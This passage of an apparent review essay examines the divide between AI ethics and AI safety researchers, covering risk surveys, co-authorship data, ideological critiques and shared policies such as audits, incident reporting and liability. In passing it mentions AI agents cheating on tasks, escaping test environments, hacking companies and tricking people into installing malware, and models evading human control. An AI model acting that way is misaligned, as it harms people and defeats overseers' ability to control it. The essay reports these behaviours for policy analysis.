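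In a separate question, everyone chose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities such as deception and self-copying (21.6%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Saeri and colleagues rightly call this dispersion rather than consensus.

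These concerns come from both camps. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors complained about concentrated power and polluted public information in 2023, while AI safety researchers have done most of the work on deception and self-copying. Both camps have reason to fear automated weapons. The experts also rated the risks assuming that governments and companies take sensible, affordable precautions. They still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Misalignment, the AI safety community's central worry, fell to 9%.

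"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion even if nobody dies, so these percentages are very weak evidence about extinction. They are also probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists usually give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a good forecasting record. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed a much broader group, 87% of whom thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

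### Who writes papers with whom

If specialists' worries overlap this much, we might expect them to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by checking which of them had written papers together. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics.

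Their main measure is homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. Suppose a department has four safety researchers and four ethics researchers, and ten pairs of them have written papers together. If both people come from the same group in eight of the ten pairs, homophily is 80%. Of the 28 possible pairs, 12 are within a group, so choosing co-authors at random would give about 43%.

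Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% among authors with at least two papers. Chance would give about 50%, since their two groups were of similar size. They randomly shuffled the labels a thousand times and found that the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

Labelling researchers as "safety" or "ethics" is a bigger problem, because many appear to belong to both camps. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, scored each paper by the share of its matches that came from the safety list, and then scored each author by adding up their papers. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had mixed scores, 27% were purely safety and 22% were purely ethics. However, one stray keyword is enough to make a score mixed, so the 51% exaggerates how many people do both kinds of work.

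The method also creates some of the homophily it measures. When two people write a paper together, that paper counts towards both their scores and makes them look alike. An author who writes only on safety and one who writes only on ethics can never have shared a paper, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller somehow assigned to a side. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this. A fairer test would label people by their early papers or doctoral subjects, then look at whom they worked with later.

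Many of the safety papers are likely to be about systems people already use, because "safety" here is broader than fear of extinction. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a paper on making a medical scanner's results easier to explain could count. The language model that removed irrelevant papers was instructed to accept, for example, a new method of stopping chatbots from producing harmful content.

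Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the groups is fragile. They say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for over 85% of the links between the groups, but in their results it is the best-connected 5% of authors who do. Of the shortest chains of co-authors joining someone in one group to someone in the other, 88.1% ran through these authors. With randomly shuffled group labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most scientific networks together, so the figure would be nearly as high for any other way of dividing the same researchers.

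Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. Ethics researchers were thus slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to each other.

Most papers in the study use only one group's vocabulary. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both lists, although the two groups often present at the same conferences. The groups are separate, but the 83.1% figure is a poor measure of how separate they are.

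### Why the camps distrust each other

Some of the bad feeling between the camps comes from training, which can easily lead each to think the other has missed the point. Johnson argues that the AI safety community mostly takes a functionalist view, in which a system is what it does, so researchers can test it by giving it inputs and scoring the outputs. The AI ethics community mostly takes a constructivist view, in which nobody can understand a system apart from the society that made it and uses it. Suppose a government's software wrongly cuts off people's benefits. A functionalist might look for the mistake in what the designers told it to optimise, while a constructivist might ask why officials wanted to automate the decision and whether the people affected could appeal.

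Bristow and colleagues describe a related disagreement about responsibility. The AI ethics community holds developers accountable for what they choose to build, while the AI safety community more often sees them as caught in a race that none of them can quit on their own. Critics may hear the race explanation as an excuse for developers' choices.

Funding adds to the resentment. Many in the AI ethics community believe that the AI safety camp has richer backers, recruits students more effectively and has placed sympathetic people in influential positions. Bristow and colleagues note that some in AI safety dispute the imbalance, and the available figures are not enough to settle the question. But some researchers lost their jobs after criticising AI companies and have since watched those companies spend heavily on safety, so their bitterness is understandable whichever side has more money.

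Each side has also disparaged the other's concerns. According to Bristow and colleagues, some safety researchers have dismissed concern about bias as a politically one-sided "pet issue", and some ethics researchers have called concern about extinction a fetish or a religion. Ethics researchers also complain, as Crawford did in 2016, that affluent white men dominate the other side and may overlook harms to other people. O'Donovan and colleagues found some support for the idea that background affects priorities. Women were more likely than men to name bias as their main worry, although few of either did (8% of women and 4% of men).

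The most serious accusation is about ideology. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds through technology, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the money and time available, and longtermists give people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements descend from early twentieth-century eugenics and share a dream of utopia through AGI, which they say gave rise to both the race to build AGI and the fear of it.

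Bristow and colleagues report two replies. One is that the acronym groups people who believe different things. This is true of AI policy, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central figure in rationalism, wants governments to ban superintelligence, while others the acronym covers are trying to build it. The other reply is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

The second reply is right about the danger itself. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but the correlation coefficient named after him, which Field used to find the two clusters of beliefs, still works. Alan Turing also warned in 1951 that machines might take control, before most of the seven movements existed. But the reply does not address the critique's point about priorities. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people may accept a good deal of harm to those alive now, and a funder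 who thinks this way will choose different projects. However, Bristow and colleagues point out that the critics themselves are unsure how widely people in AI hold these ideas.

### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examined whether disagreement about AI's risks comes mainly from ideology or moral values, in which case more evidence about AI would do little to resolve it. The study used 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview programme with many guests from science and technology. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, including some that the guest had left unstated, and sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values.

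They then paired optimists about existential risk with pessimists and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root ones were resolved.

| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 4% |

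One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences improving alongside it. He says people's own AI assistants will block a hostile AI's attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that people couldn't try again after a failure that caused extinction. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

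Koçak and colleagues also listed the causal stories guests told. Optimists often said that because people design AI, it will lack the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists most often described a superintelligence pursuing goals that left no room for humans. This contrast resembles the one between "tool" and "agent" that Field found with a questionnaire, so it is less likely that either result was produced by the study's method.

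Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss them. The language models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which optimists and pessimists argued for months, which gave them plenty of time to reveal unstated values. That project, too, found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

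However, this result is about optimists and pessimists, who are not the same as the two camps. The podcast's guests were arguing about whether AI might destroy humanity, not about whether discussing that possibility does any good. Two people could both put the risk at 5% and still disagree about how to spend the next year, and better forecasts would not bring them closer together. One might work on preventing the catastrophe because so many lives are at stake, and the other on benefits software because the people it harms need help now.

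## Can the same measures address present harms and long-term risk?

People who disagree about what matters most can still want the same law. One resident may support a lower speed limit because of the danger to children and another because of the noise. Since 2018, several scholars have looked for AI policies that the AI ethics and AI safety communities could both support for their own reasons. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the two communities would have to agree on first.

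### Proposals for ending the quarrel

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and wants them to unite against "intellectualists", who want AI for its own sake, as a scientific achievement. Presentists and futurists could both be "societalists", who want AI for its benefits to society. To illustrate, Baum rewrote the passage in which Kate Crawford had called worry about superintelligence a distraction. In Baum's version, "intellectual triumphalism" distracts from both sexist software and threats to humanity.

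The two sides would then have work to share. Baum suggests persuading more researchers to care about the effects of what they build, training officials who understand AI, and doing technical research that is useful however capable AI becomes. An example of such research is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing unintended harm. Dario Amodei, its first author, said years before he ran Anthropic that the paper's problems mattered for both present and future systems, and that both factions had praised it. Roytburg and Miller find similar overlaps today. Ethics researchers who want automated decisions to be transparent and safety researchers who study the inner workings of models are both trying to find out why a system did what it did.

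Baum's choice of opponent is out of date, because by 2026 the strongest resistance to regulation came from companies and politicians who wanted AI to grow quickly, few of whom were motivated by the science. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls this position accelerationism and thinks nobody can fully understand the dispute without considering it. A shared opponent still gives the two sides a reason to cooperate, even if it isn't the one Baum chose.

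In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argue that today's choices about research, policy and collaboration could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so anyone worried about the future should care how we handle present problems. An agency that learns to inspect hiring software, for instance, will have trained inspectors when more capable systems arrive. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that people who work on present harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who work on long-term risk. This is sensible, but it leaves open which of today's decisions will have lasting effects.

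*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who cannot settle their theoretical differences, but face an urgent practical problem, agree on what to do and leave the reasons open. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Stix and Maas suggest similar agreements in AI policy on military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and tools that let authorities shape what people see and believe. One person might want to restrict those tools to protect privacy today, and another because a government could use them to fix its own values in place permanently.

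They also warn that such an agreement may break down suddenly, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or it may be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, for example by calling on developers to "ensure responsible AI development".

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, would plot every risk on one chart by likelihood and impact. They tentatively rate bias as extremely likely with a lower impact, and extinction as unlikely with a very high impact. They compare the two camps to executives at a chemical company, one worried about spills and the other about whether the business has a future. Competent managers would plan for both. Putting extinction on the chart does not oblige anyone to act, since managers can examine a risk and decide to tolerate it.

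The chart roughly uses certainty and extremity, two of the four distinctions that Prunkl and Whittlestone found behind "near-term" and "long-term". People disagree most about these two. Estimates of p(doom) run from "vanishingly slim" to well over 10%, so each camp could draw its own chart. Sætra and Danaher also want people to separate the size of a risk from the politics of talking about it, but they expect some critics to refuse. Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those worried about present harms, and some scholars think that measuring all risks on one scale is a political act.

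Stix and Maas's proposal is therefore the most practical, because it works even among people who distrust one another. Its success depends on finding policies that both sides want and that are specific enough to enforce.

### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that separating the two sets of concerns may be a mistake. It distinguishes decisive existential risks, which come from a single abrupt event such as a superintelligence taking over, from accumulative ones, which build up through smaller disruptions. These disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases, which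 do their damage through countless emissions that each seem minor.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. The table lists the scenario's steps in order, with a reason to doubt each one.

| Step | What happens | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Harms build up | Deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance makes people censor themselves, and automation has removed nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs | Voters and governments respond to harms as they grow, as American towns did to data centres |
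| A shock | An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents | Defenders have AI too, and power grids differ from one another |
| Economic failure | Markets already weakened by AI manipulation collapse, and people riot | Exchanges can suspend trading, and people often help one another in disasters |
| A failed response | Distrust sown by fake media hinders repairs, while faulty AI disrupts hospitals and communications | Engineers can restore power to people who do not trust them |
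| Collapse | Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover | Countries have rebuilt after devastating wars |

A scenario with many steps is less likely than it sounds. If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. Kasirzadeh gives no probability, and this figure is only an illustration. It understates the danger in one respect, because society could also fail in many other ways.

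The last step is the hardest to believe. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic did show that a local crisis can become global within weeks, but the world also recovered from it.

Critics may also complain that the hypothesis is too complicated to test. In reply, Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring how harms combine and simulating the process on computers, and says that a simple story about one rogue machine leaves out how societies work. She is right about the simple story, but a theory with so many interacting causes would fit almost any bad decade. It would be easier to test if somebody named the danger signs in advance.

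People who work on bias have a different reason for caution. If present harms matter because they could bring down civilisation, an injustice that hurts a small group without destabilising society might seem to matter less. Kasirzadeh does not claim that every social harm has existential implications. Her hypothesis is more useful for giving people who fear extinction a reason to care about public trust and the security of power grids.

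Whether a risk is decisive or accumulative also affects how governments should prepare. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, much like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. She thinks accumulative risks call for many watchdogs that share data, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system. Governments could do both but would need to design the two parts differently. Measures that both camps already support would also need different designs for the two kinds of risk.

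### Independent testing

*AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argues that many present harms and the danger of losing control of AI both arise because nobody knows how to make it reliably do what its designers intend. The paper describes software that an American health system used to decide which patients needed extra care. The software estimated need from past spending, and because the system had spent less on Black patients, it underestimated how much care they needed. Today's AI agents have a similar fault when they cheat on tasks.

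Brauner and Chan, who helped to organise the 2023 extinction statement, want independent auditors to look for both present harms and long-term risks. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and they might also catch a model that could copy itself or evade human control.

A good audit of the hospital software would compare its recommendations with how ill the patients were. The auditors would need medical records from the hospital that used it, and would probably have to wait until it had been in service for some time. They would learn little from testing a general-purpose model in the laboratory, because one customer may use it to rank patients and another to write letters. The hospital should also publish the results, so that patients can challenge them.

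An auditor who fears loss of control has to start well before a model's release, because companies often use new models internally before selling them and a test just before release could come too late. Asterisk's *Common Ground* essay calls for independent evaluation both during training and at the end of it. These auditors would need deep access to the model and might have good reason to keep some findings secret, such as how an agent escaped its test environment.

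If a law required only "independent testing before release", the testing would therefore come too early for the hospital and too late for the laboratory. Brauner and Chan's proposal is better because it would have a standards body check systems both before and after deployment. It would also cost more, since few auditors are qualified to do both kinds of check.

### Incident reporting

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments, relying on risk profiles made with AI. Brauner and Chan say this pushed the families into poverty. Each family could see that its own letter was wrong, but not how many others had received one. If the authority had had to report every successful complaint to an outside body, somebody might have noticed the pattern sooner.

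People worried about loss of control want a different kind of report, one that covers dangerous behaviour even when it harms nobody. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, lawmakers described AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour "a warning shot". Such warnings are most useful when they come before any harm. If an agent tries to escape and fails, its developer has learned something that other developers and governments urgently need to know.

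A reporting law has to define who must report and what counts as an incident. In a case like that of the Dutch families, the organisation using the software should report, and it should include small errors that look serious only when added together. If an AI system tries to escape and fails, the developer should report the attempt within days, even though there is no victim. A law that required reports only after several deaths or a billion dollars in damage would miss both cases.

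The two sides might also disagree about publicity. *Common Ground* calls for information about safety incidents to reach the public quickly, whereas a security agency would rather repair a weakness before anyone else hears of it. This disagreement seems manageable, because the agency could announce an incident and delay releasing the technical details. Of the three measures, incident reporting looks the easiest to share, since one office could collect both kinds of report.

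### Legal liability

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, present the view of AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on present harms. They say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, but want people to talk about accountability rather than AGI. Making companies pay for the damage they cause is a familiar form of accountability. As Sætra and Danaher point out, it compensates victims and deters other companies.

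Liability law is well suited to present harms. If a hospital uses software to rank patients and refuses one of them care as a result, that patient is alive to sue and the hospital can afford to pay. The main difficulty is proof, because the patient cannot see how the software ranked anyone. Lawmakers could help by requiring companies to hand over their records or to show that their systems were not at fault. They would also have to divide responsibility between the hospital and the developer.

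Liability works less well as the damage grows, because a company can lose no more than everything it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the law gives it no further reason to avoid one ten times larger. After human extinction, there would be no claimant or court. Insurance has a similar limit. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in any year, and it would fail if they all burned down at once. Sætra and Danaher call transferring a risk to somebody else "a nice option for corporations" but not for society.

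To reduce extreme risks, liability must therefore apply before a disaster happens. A government could fine a company for breaking a safety rule even when nobody was hurt, or require it to insure against accidents that are large but still payable. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the company's precautions. These measures would do little for the patient, who needs a cheap way to bring a claim. A bill could contain both sets of provisions, but if its sponsors had to drop one set to get it passed, the two camps would probably disagree about which to keep.

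### Where the two concerns conflict

Money is the most obvious source of conflict, but Häggström points out that the conflict depends on whether total funding is fixed. If alarm about safety persuades funders to spend more overall, AI ethics could get a smaller share and still end up with more money. Häggström, who says he sympathizes more with AI safety, cites a preliminary study that found a net gain in attention and resources for AI ethics during the rest of 2023, after the two open letters. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also drawing attention to AI then, so the letters may not have caused the gain.

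Even if total resources grow, an agency with ten inspectors this year must still choose between inspecting welfare software and inspecting the leading laboratories. Hiring more inspectors is difficult because, as Baum noted, private companies pay AI experts so well. Brauner and Chan urge companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safer and studying its social effects. Both camps would then gain without taking money from each other, but the companies would have to agree or be made to comply.

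The open release of models is a harder problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run and modify the model. Independent researchers can search it for bias, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to a technology company. But nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. People who fear that terrorists will misuse AI, or that copies will run beyond anyone's control, therefore want limits on release. In July 2026 Nvidia and other large technology firms urged American policymakers not to ban open models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Open release also divides people who care about present harms, because somebody can use a model without safeguards to make pornographic fakes of a neighbour.

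Limits on open release would also leave more power with the few companies that can afford to train the best models. That has advantages for someone worried about a decisive catastrophe, because inspectors can watch three laboratories more easily than three hundred, and three companies might agree to slow down. But concentrated power is already one of the critics' main complaints, and it could end in a permanent dictatorship. Brauner and Chan want democratic oversight of the computing power that AI needs. This would weaken the companies' control but strengthen the government's, which will worry some people.

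Halting AI development would delay benefits such as new medicines and leave most present harms in place. Biased software already in use would keep making decisions during a ban on training more capable models. But a ban limited to new models would let people keep using the existing ones they find helpful. In *Common Ground*, even the writers who expect superintelligence within about a decade agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.

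The journalist Kelsey Piper argues that recursive self-improvement would worsen the harms that critics name. If AI took over AI research and improved much faster as a result, people would have less time to retrain before losing their jobs, and legislators would have less time to write rules. The company that controlled the process could gain a lead that no competitor or regulator could close. Someone who cares about jobs and corporate power would then have reason to support slowing or halting the process, even if they considered extinction a fantasy.

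Piper's reply won't persuade people who think recursive self-improvement is impossible. It also applies better to some harms than to others, since a rapidly improving AI might well make fewer mistakes about who deserves a benefit payment. But it does not require anyone to accept a particular estimate of p(doom), so it suits the kind of agreement Stix and Maas recommend.

### What people have signed together

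A mixed group met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to write the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It condemns a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. When the institute released it on 4 March, its supporters included labour unions, faith groups, progressives and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles in the declaration, grouped under five themes.

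More than 40 organisations signed the principles, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. The principles address both present harms and long-term risk, and include protecting children from manipulative AI, labelling chatbots, preventing monopolies, holding developers responsible for harm and enforcing independent safety standards. But the coalition is broader politically than academically. A union and a church can support the same list as people who fear superintelligence, but that doesn't mean researchers on bias and researchers on extinction have settled their dispute. Supporters of such a long list can also have very different priorities, which they will have to reveal when a legislature has time for only two or three of the 34 principles.

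Later that month, The Elders (2026), a group of former political leaders, published a declaration with AI leaders and Nobel prize winners. The signatories said that AI's harms are "already visible, and expanding rapidly" and that the gap in governance is becoming a crisis as AI's capabilities accelerate. They cited both present harms and future capabilities in demanding that governments regulate AI companies.

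The November 2025 essay *Common Ground* brought together three people who had written *AI 2027* and two, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed letting current AI control critical systems, including data centres, government decisions and nuclear weapons. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for independent researchers, which would help someone investigating a hiring tool as much as someone investigating a dangerous model.

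Narayanan has also said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He said that the two coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

The *AI 2027* group and Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree about a great deal. The group expects other methods of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so it considers alignment essential, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in those methods. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group also rejects labeling some risks speculative and then giving them a lower priority. Kapoor and Narayanan have explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find.

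They all thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently, but Claude's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis had proved them wrong by October 2026. Stix and Maas had worried that agreements of this kind would break when circumstances changed, but this one should survive because audits and whistleblower protection make sense whether AI improves quickly or slowly. It will be harder to maintain if a company openly hands its research over to AI, since the authors agreed only that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.
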